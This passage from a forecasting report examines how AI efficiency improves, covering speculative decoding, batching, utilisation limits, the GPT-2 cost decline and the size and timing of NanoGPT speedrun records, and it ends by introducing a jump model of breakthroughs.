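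Suppose the only possible next words are "cat" and "dog". The draft model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the large model gives them 50% each. When the draft model proposes "cat", the program accepts it with probability 5/7, so accepted "cat" proposals make up 50% of all cases. The program always accepts "dog", which adds another 30%, for an overall acceptance rate of 80%. In the remaining 20% of cases, the program replaces "cat" with "dog", so each word appears half the time, matching the large model's probabilities.

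With an acceptance rate α and k drafted tokens, one pass of the large model produces on average

1 + α + α² + … + α^k = (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens, if each token's chance of acceptance is independent. In this calculation, drafting a token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model.

| Acceptance rate | Tokens per pass, 4 drafted | Speed-up, 4 drafted | Speed-up, 8 drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
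| 60% | 2.3 | 1.9× | 1.8× |
| 80% | 3.4 | 2.8× | 3.1× |
| 90% | 4.1 | 3.4× | 4.4× |

Longer drafts help only if the draft model is good. Even if drafting took no time and drafts could be any length, the speed-up couldn't exceed 1 / (1 − α), which is 5× at an acceptance rate (α) of 80%.

Speculative decoding saves time but uses more FLOP. At an 80% acceptance rate, the large model processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens, about 1.5 times the usual arithmetic per token. On a busy server whose arithmetic units are already full, the gain shrinks or disappears. This may be one reason OpenAI's reported improvement in 2026 was only a little over 15%. OpenAI may also already have been using an earlier form of the method, which would leave less to gain.

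### Batching

Batching lets many users share one reading of the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits takes up 140 GB. Four A100s together hold 320 GB and read 8 TB per second, so they read the parameters in 17.5 milliseconds, whether a forward pass produces one token for one user or 64 tokens for 64 users.

With the 8 key-value heads of the earlier example, reading the KV caches of 64 conversations of 2,000 tokens each adds about 5 milliseconds, so the cost per token is nearly 50 times lower than for a single user. With texts of 131,072 tokens, each cache takes up 43 GB and only four users fit in memory, so the cost per token is only 2.3 times lower.

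Larger batches lower providers' costs but make each user wait longer. OpenAI sells a mode of GPT-5.6 Sol that responds up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price, and smaller batches are a plausible reason for the difference.

The best recent measurements combine the gains from batching with those from other improvements. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system serves up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the older H200 when both run DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the same required speed. That figure is a vendor's best case, and it includes gains from new chips, faster links, 4-bit arithmetic and better software, so a forecaster can't use it to isolate the effect of batching.

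### Shorter reasoning

A reasoning model can also become cheaper by reaching the same answer in fewer tokens. Tunguz (2026) describes a Microsoft model that scores 71.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, using about a third as many tokens as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. At an equal price per token, it would cost about a third as much to run.

Failed attempts also add to the price of a correct answer. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per correct answer. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses this kind of measure to compare ways of spending compute on an answer. Running a model several times and taking a majority vote, or asking it to revise its work, rarely improved results enough to justify the cost. A method that gives the model a token budget showed some promise. Better models did more to lower the cost per correct answer than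 any of these techniques.

A model with a lower token price can therefore cost more to use. This happened in 32% of cases when researchers from three universities and Microsoft ran models on more than 6,800 tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget*. In one example, Google's lower-priced Gemini 3 Flash used $14 of tokens and failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded for $1.

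### Why spending at the frontier still rises

Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running whichever model holds the record on a benchmark has risen 3× to 18× a year. This can happen even as prices fall. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times more of it, the record costs 10 times more. On GPQA Diamond, about half the progress among the most cost-effective models disappears once the cost of running the test is held constant. The effect is smaller for software and mathematics.

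Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its prices by 75%. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) attributes the increase to longer answers and more reasoning.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks* points out that spending per task rises both when models take on work that would have taken a person longer and when they use more compute relative to what a person would charge. AI loses some of its cost advantage only in the second case, so not all of the extra spending is waste. For example, paying $50 for a task that would take a person a week is a better deal than paying $1 for one that would take five minutes.

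Users also spend what they save from lower prices on better models. The average price per token, weighted by use, stayed roughly flat while the price of a given capability fell (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025). Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025 version) estimate that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1% in the short run, so total spending on a given model would hardly change. The move to more capable models and larger tasks probably explains more of the growth in spending.

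### Why prices say little about training efficiency

The 3× a year estimated from prices is close to the 2.8× that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining compute, but the two could easily have differed, because speculative decoding, batching and smaller margins lower prices without making pretraining more efficient. Some savings also require more training compute. By the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 14.5 trillion tokens would match Chinchilla's loss. It would take a seventh of the FLOP per token to run, but about 1.5 times as much compute to train. A price series would show a large improvement even though training had become less efficient.

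Conversely, a developer who discovers a better training method may use it to build a larger and more capable model, which costs more to run.

Reinforcement learning is the main exception, because the model has to generate large numbers of answers during training. Faster generation therefore makes this stage of training cheaper, just as it makes serving users cheaper. As developers devote more of their training compute to reinforcement learning, a larger share of inference savings will carry over to training. Estimating how much would require knowing what generation costs the developer, which can't be inferred from public prices because they include the seller's margin.

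## Which gains can be multiplied together, and which run out?

Faster generation shortens reinforcement learning only in proportion to the time that training spends on generation. Amdahl's law states this limit for any job. If one part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

An attention step that runs 3× faster speeds up the whole run by 1.15× if attention takes 20% of the time, and by 1.67× if it takes 60%. Even if attention took no time, the speedups would be only 1.25× and 2.5×.

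For this reason, multiplying speed-ups often gives the wrong total. Suppose attention takes 60 hours of a 100-hour run. The faster kernel cuts that to 20 hours, so the whole run takes 60 hours, a gain of 1.67×. A second 3× improvement to attention saves only another 13 hours, for a total gain of 2.1× instead of 1.67 × 1.67 = 2.8×. When improvements affect different parts of the run, multiplying gives too low a total. Doubling the speed of everything except attention gives 1.25× by itself. Combined with the faster kernel, it cuts the run to 40 hours, a gain of 2.5×, although 1.67 × 1.25 is only 2.1.

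Gains multiply exactly when they affect separate terms of a product, as in

cost of training = FLOP needed × price per FLOP of peak capacity / utilisation.

Halving a run's FLOP and raising utilisation from 40% to 60% cuts its cost to a third, provided neither change affects the other. But improvements that reduce FLOP can overlap. The MIT group measured a combined gain of 7.9×, while multiplying the individual gains predicted 21.7×.

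### The ceiling on utilisation

A program that runs at 40% of a chip's peak can become at most 2.5 times faster on that chip. If algorithms improve 4× a year, this one-time gain equals eight months of progress.

Steven Byrnes, who admits to having no experience of training language models, builds on this limit in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). Byrnes uses "optimisations" to mean work tied to a particular chip and set-up, such as faster kernels, quantisation and ways of dividing a model among chips. Byrnes guesses that optimisations on a fixed set-up might give a 20× gain over a careless first version, or 3× over one that already has the easy fixes. They can't keep giving 10× every two years, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and quantisation can't go below 1 bit.

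Developers nevertheless have to keep optimising, because chips and clusters change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that exchanging data between 64 chips adds 10–15% overhead, and that splitting a model into four consecutive stages leaves chips idle for 15–25% of the time. Kernels can also stop working on new chips. FlashAttention-3 did not run on Blackwell chips because Nvidia had replaced the matrix instructions it used, according to the developers of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models.

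A commenter on Byrnes's article collected the first five figures below, and the last comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Training run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| PaLM, 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale, 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4, 2025 | 32,000 H100 | 39% |
| Beam, 2026 | B300 | 21%, or 18% including restarts |

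The commenter argued that system efficiency had therefore changed by less than 2×, not 20×. But these runs used different chips and ever larger clusters, whereas Byrnes's 20× compares good and bad code on the same hardware. Byrnes expects outsiders to see a flat trend when engineers work hard just to keep utilisation steady. Beam's developers reached 21% after optimising, which shows that some recent runs still have a lot of room to improve.

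### Counting the same gain twice

Byrnes describes a company whose utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. If the company doubled its chips, its useful computation doubled too. A forecaster who multiplies 2× for the chips by 1.5× for the engineers' work gets 3×, which wrongly counts the recovered utilisation as a new gain.

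Without the engineers' work, useful computation would have grown by only 1.33×. But any forecast that assumes constant utilisation already includes the gain from that work, as well as the gains from FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4.

Number formats create the same problem when a forecast of chip speeds already includes faster low-precision arithmetic. A chip's peak speed also depends on the format. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on up to 160 billion tokens. A 4-bit recipe processed 37,200 tokens per second on each chip, compared with 18,800 at 16 bits. Measured against the chip's 16-bit peak, utilisation rose from about 44% to 86%, and a better 4-bit program could exceed 100%.

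However, the 4-bit model's final loss was 2.11% higher. On the scaling curve of Kaplan and colleagues, closing that gap would take about 50% more compute, which reduces the twofold speed-up to roughly 1.3×. A more cautious recipe kept the last four blocks of layers at 16 bits. It ran 1.44 times as fast as 16-bit training with a loss 0.87% higher, and the same calculation reduces its speed-up to about 1.2×.

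Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of 4× a year contains double counting of this kind. Compounded over seven years, it would give 16,000×, which Byrnes finds absurd, and even a generous reading would give at least 3,000×. But Amodei offered 4× as the current rate and cited 1.68× from a paper published in 2020. If the annual rate had climbed steadily from 1.68× to 4× over seven years, the total would be about 800×, so 16,000× is not a fair summary of Amodei's view. Byrnes's suspicion is still reasonable, because Amodei also said that the older figure left out "efficiency and hardware", which suggests that the 4× may include some of both.

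### What Byrnes expects from each kind of progress

| Kind of progress | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | A large gain from the Transformer and a correction from Chinchilla, then perhaps 10× at most since 2018, or about 30% a year |
| Designs that allow long contexts | Probably very important, but no figure |
| Optimisations | Large at first on any fixed set-up, with a ceiling |
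| Data | Important for capability, but no overall figure for training |
| Reasoning training, human feedback, images and tools | Important, but hard to express as efficiency |

The figure for learning algorithms is the easiest to dispute. It relies on the MIT ablations, and the commenter who collected the utilisation figures listed more than a dozen techniques from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that the MIT group didn't test. One of them, the Muon optimiser, might alone give a 2× saving. Byrnes accepted some of this and raised the estimate from 3–5× to 10×.

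The same commenter pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training text included about 20 times as much text from books. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better data and how much from better methods, but it does show that details not identified in any paper can produce a tenfold gain.

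Hans Gundlach raises a different objection in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), arguing that much of the work on kernels and parallel training makes larger models possible instead of making existing ones cheaper. Without this work, limits on memory and data movement would prevent some training runs. A cost comparison for a small model doesn't measure this benefit. A forecaster could treat the work as a condition for compute growth instead of a multiplier, because if it stopped, training runs would stop growing before the supply of chips did.

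### Splitting the 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours, for about $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, spent about $73 and 3.04 hours on eight H100s to train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy puts the cost reduction at 600× in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

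Byrnes suggests how the total might divide:

6 (hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimisations) × 8 (data) = 600.

Byrnes offers this only as a check on whether his account is plausible. The total comes from Karpathy and the hardware factor from a trend of 30% a year, but the other three factors are guesses that, multiplied with the hardware factor, give that total.

The hardware factor is sensitive to the assumed growth in chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI now estimates that growth at 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, although it counts bit-operations rather than FLOP. Over seven years that compounds to 16×, with a range of 9× to 35×. At 16×, everything else would have to explain a gain of 37× instead of 100×.

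In this case, actual rental prices support the lower figure. A TPU v3 device had a peak of 420 TFLOP/s and cost $8 an hour. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s and cost about $3 an hour, so a dollar bought 6.3 times as much peak capacity. Rental prices include the provider's margin, though, and the result depends heavily on which price is used. The documentation for *nanochat*, Karpathy's training program, gives a later cost of $48 at standard rates but about $15 on spare capacity. Using the lower price would triple the apparent progress with no change in technology.

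### What remains after counting FLOP

Gundlach compares GPT-2 with Karpathy's earlier replication, from 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* reports that the replication ran for 24 hours on eight H100s, which together cost $28 an hour. The cost fell 74×, from $50,000 to $672. Gundlach attributes about 11× to cheaper hardware and 3× to using fewer FLOP, which leaves about 2.25× for higher utilisation and other gains that don't reduce FLOP.

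The 11× is probably double what it should be. Gundlach uses an H100 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, but Shah and colleagues give 989 for 16-bit matrix multiplication. The higher number assumes structured sparsity, in which the chip skips zeros that occur in a fixed pattern. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) says this often causes confusion because vendors usually advertise the sparse figure. With a peak of 989, hardware accounts for about 5.5× and the remainder grows to 4.5×, or 3.9× if GPT-2 cost $43,000.

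The largest uncertainty is the number of passes OpenAI made over its training text, and OpenAI never published it. Gundlach assumes 10 passes and cites other estimates of 12, 20 and 100. By Epoch AI's formula, which Gundlach quotes, each pass took about 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At full speed, the 32 devices could have done 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 168 hours. According to its documentation, the *nanochat* run used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 46% utilisation over 3.04 hours. After setting aside the 6.3× for hardware, these figures are enough to calculate how the rest of the 600× divides.

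| Passes by GPT-2 | GPT-2's utilisation | Gain from fewer FLOP | Gain from utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 24× | 3.9× |
| 12 | 14% | 29× | 3.3× |
| 20 | 24% | 48× | 2.0× |
| 100 | 118% | Impossible | Impossible |

A hundred passes would have required more arithmetic than the devices could do. Byrnes guessed 40× for algorithms and data together and 2.5× for optimisations, which falls between the rows for 12 and 20 passes. Gundlach rejected 20 passes because it seemed to imply that efficiency outside FLOP had fallen, but if we use the H100's ordinary peak, 20 passes leaves a believable gain of about 2×.

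In each possible case, using fewer FLOP saved much more than raising utilisation did. Most of the utilisation gain had been made by 2024. In a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model quickly, Gundlach finds a gain of only about 1.1× from non-FLOP improvements between 2024 and 2026.

Dividing the FLOP savings between algorithms and data is harder. In March 2026 a new dataset cut the *nanochat* record from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a 1.37× speedup, though the new model also beat GPT-2's score by a smaller margin. Gundlach thinks higher-quality text saved 2× to 4× at a fixed amount of data, and that much of the remaining data gain came from using text more effectively, for example by not repeating it ten times. If so, part of Byrnes's 8× was a one-time correction, like Chinchilla's.

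### Which gains can continue

Distillation is the hardest gain to classify. Byrnes considers it the main reason that the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls about 3× a year. A commenter objected that the invention of distillation brought a single gain, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that the cost of a given level of performance still falls if, for example, a 40-billion-parameter student of a newer Claude model performs as well as a 100-billion-parameter student of an older one. Both points hold, since the method itself gives a bounded gain and each better teacher lowers the cost again. A forecast that already includes progress in frontier training should therefore not add distillation as an independent source of progress.

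In the table, "open-ended" means only that nobody has identified a ceiling close to current practice.

| Source of gain | Bounded or open-ended | FLOP or non-FLOP | Training or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Bounded: at most 1.4× more from 71% utilisation | Non-FLOP | Both, but mainly training and reading prompts |
| KV-cache designs | Bounded at a given context length, with larger gains on longer texts | Mainly non-FLOP; sparse and linear attention also save FLOP | Mainly inference, including generation during reinforcement learning |
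| Quantisation | Bounded: at most 4× from 4 bits to 1, with heavy losses before that | Non-FLOP | Both, with larger savings in inference so far |
| Architecture | Open-ended, though any single design gives a limited gain at a given scale | FLOP | Both |
| Data | Open-ended for new data; filtering helps less as models grow | FLOP | Training, and inference when a smaller model becomes good enough |
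| Distillation | Bounded by the teacher, so it continues only while teachers improve | FLOP | Mainly inference; it also makes the student cheaper to train if the teacher's cost is left out |

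## How often do improvements arrive, and how large are they?

Studies of annual rates reveal little about how often improvements arrive or how large each one is, because they fit a smooth trend to models that differ in many ways at once. The best public record of individual improvements is the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest to train a GPT-2-sized model quickly. Gundlach found only a small gain there from anything other than using fewer FLOP.

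The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) fix the hardware at eight H100s and the target at a loss of 3.28 on a held-out sample of web text. Contestants can change the architecture, the optimiser, the batch size or the code, but not the stream of training text. Every record has a date, a training time and a description. Since the target and the hardware stay the same, dividing the old training time by the new one gives the speedup from each improvement, though in wall-clock time rather than FLOP.

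### Many small steps and a few large ones

The published table covers 41 records, from 45 minutes on 28 May 2024 to 2.345 minutes on 24 October 2025. The median speedup across the 40 steps between them is 1.034×. The five largest steps account for 54% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

| Record | Date | Main changes | Multiplier | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | October 2024 | New activation function, normalised queries and keys, zero initialisation, padded embeddings | 1.47× | 13% |
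| 2 | June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary positional encoding | 1.43× | 12% |
| 12 | November 2024 | FlexAttention, a library for efficient attention patterns | 1.43× | 12% |
| 9 | November 2024 | Extra skip connections, optimiser warm-up, a cap on the output scores | 1.32× | 9% |
| 3 | October 2024 | The Muon optimiser | 1.26× | 8% |

Together these five made training 5.0 times faster, and the other 35 made it another 3.9 times faster.

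The records came in bursts. The median gap between them was 4 days, but the average was 13, because two gaps of about four months took up nearly half of the period. Two stretches, October to mid-December 2024 and early September to early October 2025, made up a fifth of the time but contained 27 of the 40 steps. If records arrived at random at a constant rate, with an average gap of 13 days, a given gap would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting four months. The most likely reason for the bursts is that a few people do most of the work. One contributor set or helped to set seven of the 12 records in the second burst.

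The contest has continued since then, and METR (2026) counts 77 records by March 2026. The time had by then fallen to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. Combining that figure with the published table gives three periods.

| Records | Period | Average gap | Average step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–21 | May 2024 to January 2025 | 12 days | 1.15× | 15.3× |
| 22–41 | January to October 2025 | 14 days | 1.013× | 1.29× |
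| 42–77 | October 2025 to March 2026 | About 4 days | 1.014× | 1.64× |

Progress sped up from 1.4× a year in the second-to-last period to more than 3× a year in the last. The average improvement hardly changed in size, and nearly all of the acceleration came from more frequent records. A model that tracks only the size of improvements would not have captured it.

### What counts as one improvement

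The size of a step depends partly on how contributors group their changes. The speedrun has a second track for a model with 350 million parameters, where the first record was 5.8 hours and the second, in January 2025, was 29.3 minutes, an 11.9× improvement. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, achieved this by scaling up the code from the smaller track, where similar progress had taken 19 steps. A forecaster who had only the second track's table would overestimate how much training efficiency typically improves in one step.

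Smaller bundles of changes are also common. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates the time saved by 16 separate changes in 2025. Record 40, the largest improvement that year after January, saved 5.3 seconds. About 2 seconds came from letting the model subtract the contribution of its early layers before predicting, 1.5 seconds from resizing some parameters, and the rest presumably from tuning. Record 32 also combined at least three changes, each saving a second or less. A typical single idea therefore saves less time than a typical record.

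Measurement changes can be as large as the improvements themselves. After record 21 the organisers changed the timing rules and updated the software, and the same program went from 2.933 to 3.014 minutes. That shift of nearly 3% is larger than all but two of the next 20 steps. (The figures above measure record 22 from the new time.)

### Where the ideas came from

METR used Claude Code to classify each of the 77 records by how non-obvious its idea was and where the idea came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0 times, and new inventions 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention (Muon), but a third of the later ones were. The large early steps therefore mostly show how quickly a small group can catch up with published research, rather than how quickly research advances.

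Simpler changes also contributed more than deeper ones. METR attributes about 21× of the 31× to changes it rates as shallow, such as upgrading a library, or moderate, such as adapting a known technique with some expertise. Deeper changes account for the remaining 1.5× or so, including 1.26× from Muon alone. But Muon was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and its effect on those could be worth far more than its place in this table suggests.

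Gundlach also finds that most records are modest steps, and puts the long-run rate at about 1.6× a year. The contest gained 31× in under two years, but Gundlach spreads that gain over the seven years since GPT-2, on the view that contestants were largely collecting improvements from the whole period. The result is very close to the 1.58× a year that the MIT experiments imply for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the agreement is partly coincidence, because the MIT figure starts in 2012 and includes the switch to the Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the MIT experiments predict a gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77×.

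By Gundlach's rough estimate, better data and better use of it would raise the speedrun figure to about 2.2× a year. Parker Whitfill, whose analysis METR cites, estimates that training on fixed hardware became about 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026, and that FLOP efficiency improved by roughly 1.6× to 1.7× a year. Faster execution would then account for the remaining factor of roughly 20, most of it gained before the contest began, because the 2024 starting code already used FlashAttention and other fast software.

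Four of the 77 records are credited to an AI agent alongside a human, and METR rates all four as shallow or moderate. They include a faster kernel for computing the loss and better memory access. One of the agents also discovered that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. The only one of the four in the published table, from the company Hiverge, was a 1.012× step. METR warns against drawing strong conclusions from these records, since recent human records look similar and nobody has disclosed how much compute the agents used or how closely people guided them. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that an automated research system from Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a 1.03× step that is about twice the average recent step.

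### Do the steps shrink as records accumulate?

Contestants had tried to complete video games as fast as possible long before anyone did the same with language models, and their records are much more plentiful. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, analysed 1,731 records in 25 categories of popular games. If R_t is the t-th record time in a category, their model is

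ln(ln(R_t / R_(t+1))) = α + β × ln(t) + ε,

where α and β can differ between categories and ε is a random error with a normal distribution. The inner logarithm is the jump size, so the same equation can be written as

jump size = e^α × t^β × e^ε.

Since β is negative, jumps shrink as a power of the record number. Across the first 50 records in each category, α averaged −2.48 and β averaged −0.93. These averages imply a typical jump of 8.3% for the first improvement, 1.0% for the tenth and 0.2% for the fiftieth.

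If β is below −1, all future jumps add up to a finite total, so the record can never fall below some minimum time. If β is −1 or higher, the total grows without limit. The β values for the video games are too close to −1 to tell which case applies.

Erdil and Sevilla applied the same idea to machine-learning benchmarks, using 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. They converted error rates to log-odds, so that cutting errors from 20% to 10% counts as a jump of 0.81. β was about −0.57, so jumps shrank more slowly than in the games, and there was no sign of an approaching limit. They also predicted the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks from the earlier ones, with an average error of 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement. A model in which jumps shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%, because no benchmark had more than 13 improvements.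 The improvements came partly from larger models and more compute, so they don't measure algorithmic efficiency alone.

The random error matters as much as the trend. Its standard deviation is about 1 on the logarithmic scale, so a 95% interval for the size of the next jump spans a factor of roughly 50. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that a jump ten times the usual size comes at most once in fifty improvements. If the usual improvement is 1.4%, as in the recent NanoGPT records, such a jump is an improvement of about 15%, not a tenfold gain in efficiency.

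They modelled timing only crudely. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the gap between records. If the line sloped upwards, they drew future gaps from it; otherwise, they resampled past gaps. Combined with the formula for jump sizes, this method predicted the record eight weeks ahead with an average error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for assuming no change.

Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps between records were constant or grew slowly. The NanoGPT gaps didn't grow, with a median of 6 days for the first 20 and 4 days for the next 20. If each attempt were an independent random draw and people made attempts at a constant rate, the gaps would grow exponentially, because a record in the top 10% of possible results would take about ten attempts to beat and the next, in the top 5% or so, would take about twenty. Attempts must therefore become more frequent or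 better informed as a field matures.

The NanoGPT records also test the formula on data that Erdil and Sevilla didn't have. Fitting the equation to the first 40 steps gives a β of about −1.3, with a standard error of 0.17, so jumps shrank even faster than in the video games. The fitted curve predicts a combined gain of about 1.4× over the next 36 steps, but the actual gain was 1.64×. The prediction was too low because step sizes fell sharply while contestants were importing known techniques, then settled at a little over 1% each. METR (2026) later analyzed 82 records and likewise found a bend around record 19, with no improvement above 8% after it. Erdil and Sevilla noticed similar breaks in some games, where slow progress suddenly became fast, but left them out of the model because there were too few to study.

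### Larger jumps, inside laboratories and in other fields

The steps in the NanoGPT table are all much smaller than the largest improvements that AI companies describe. Only five of the 40 steps reach 1.2×, and none reaches 1.5×. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that every leading company frequently finds small compute multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes finds medium ones of about 2×, and once in a while finds very large ones of about 10×.

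| Amodei's class | Multiplier | Jump size | Months of progress at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.2× | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 2× | 0.69 | 6 |
| Very large | 10× | 2.30 | 20 |

One very large improvement equals about 13 small ones, so the total over a few years depends heavily on whether a very large one arrives. Amodei gives no counts, so these classes are a description from memory rather than a dataset. An executive is also unlikely to mention a 1% gain, and a multiplier that a company reports as one improvement may combine many small changes, like the 11.9× jump on the larger NanoGPT track. Still, the gain of around 10× from reasoning training on some benchmarks shows that jumps of the largest class happen.

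Base rates of improvement vary widely across other kinds of software. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks seven public series of optimisation records, including NanoGPT. Five of the other six have quite different histories.

| Series | What happened |
|---|---|
| Gurobi, software for scheduling and similar planning problems | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in four yearly releases, on fixed hardware |
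| Stockfish, a chess engine | About 50 rating points a year from 2013 to 2026 |
| Exponent for multiplying very large matrices | From 2.807 in 1969 to 2.376 in 1990, but six improvements since 2010 moved it by only 0.0024 |
| Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia text | No new record since October 2023 |
| CIFAR-10, training an image classifier quickly | The latest recognised record, set by Hiverge's AI, cut the time by about 23% |

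The pace of improvement can also change within a field. An earlier review, which METR quotes, found that some programs similar to Gurobi had roughly doubled in speed every year. By August 2026, METR saw no clear acceleration in any of the seven series, although the number of reported software vulnerabilities had risen steeply. METR finds the lack of acceleration puzzling because researchers had reported that AI could beat the best known results on several optimisation problems at trivial cost.

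Sherry and Thompson surveyed 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), using textbooks and research papers going back to the 1940s. Nearly half had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved by orders of magnitude more than hardware. A base rate taken from famous successes would therefore be much too high for a typical algorithm. This is less of a problem for language-model training, because it has many parts that can improve separately. The gains in the survey were larger for larger problems, as they are for the Transformer.

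The usual reference for abrupt jumps is a 2020 study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. It examined 37 technological trends and found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The group chose many of the trends because they seemed likely to contain such jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. Measuring jumps in years of previous progress also suits slow trends better than fast ones. At 4× a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about a million, so even a 10× improvement to language-model training would fall far short of the ten-year minimum that AI Impacts uses for a discontinuity. Large jumps in efficiency can therefore matter a great deal to a forecast without counting as discontinuities.

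### What the records leave out

Every table of records omits the failures. The two leading NanoGPT contributors whom METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One had spent about 20 hours experimenting before a single record showed any promise. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried changes on a couple of dozen branches of the code to save 0.6 seconds. About a third of the ideas failed in the first run. The surviving idea removes the part of each attention output that repeats the token's own value, with a strength learned for each head.

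AI agents produce even more failed attempts. The company Prime Intellect had agents compete on a related contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimiser and its settings. The agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours to lower the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a gain of 2%. The number of records shows how often improvements arrived at the level of effort people happened to make, but not the success rate per attempt, which a forecaster would need to predict what ten times more attempts would bring.

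Very small gains go unrecorded for a different reason, which is that two runs of the same NanoGPT program end with slightly different losses. Contestants therefore have to show statistically that a new version still reaches the target. The Yale team treated any change in loss below about 0.0014 as undetectable. Stopping the old program 30 steps earlier saved 1.64 seconds and raised the loss by 0.0038. At that ratio, an undetectable change in loss can correspond to as much as 0.6 seconds, which is the entire improvement in the team's record. Ten undetected gains of 0.5% would add up to more than any single step in the table since January 2025.

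Noise can also make gains appear where there are none, because anyone who keeps the best of many measurements will keep some lucky ones. When METR ran AI agents on the speedrun, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but rerunning their final programs showed no improvement. Some accepted records also fell short of the target loss. Jordan and the other organisers learned after the fact that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had reached only about 3.281. They let the records stand because the likely cause was a change they had made themselves.

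AI companies keep improvements of every size secret, and may hide more of the valuable ones. METR considers it quite plausible that they are finding efficiency gains at an increasing rate without disclosing them. Some also limit what outsiders can do with their models. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which METR quotes, describes measures that make the model less useful for developing leading language models. A flat public record is therefore only weak evidence that the companies' internal progress isn't speeding up.

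Some NanoGPT tricks may not work on other models. Jordan and colleagues expect that a few won't scale, including the cap on output scores that was part of record 9. Most but not all of the gain carried over when they tested an early version of the code on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched GPT-2's score on a benchmark 2.5 times more cheaply than Karpathy's code, whereas the same version was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster on the small model.

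The speedrun can also miss improvements that would help larger runs. The Yale team rejected several optimisers that build up long-term averages, because a run of about 1,450 steps ends before the averages become useful. One of them needs tens of thousands of steps, which a large training run has. A contest with a small model also can't reward improvements whose advantage grows with compute. The Transformer and Chinchilla were improvements of this kind, and they produced most of the training gains up to 2023. NanoGPT is therefore good evidence about how often small improvements arrive, but very poor evidence about how often the largest ones do.

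## How should a forecast represent discrete breakthroughs?

A smooth growth rate spreads rare, large improvements evenly over the years. A jump model keeps them separate by treating the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency as a steady drift plus a sum of jumps:

ln A(t) = μ × t + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N(t).

A(t) is the accumulated efficiency multiplier after t years, starting from 1. Each J is the jump size of one improvement, and N(t) is the number of improvements by year t. The drift μ represents changes too small to record individually.

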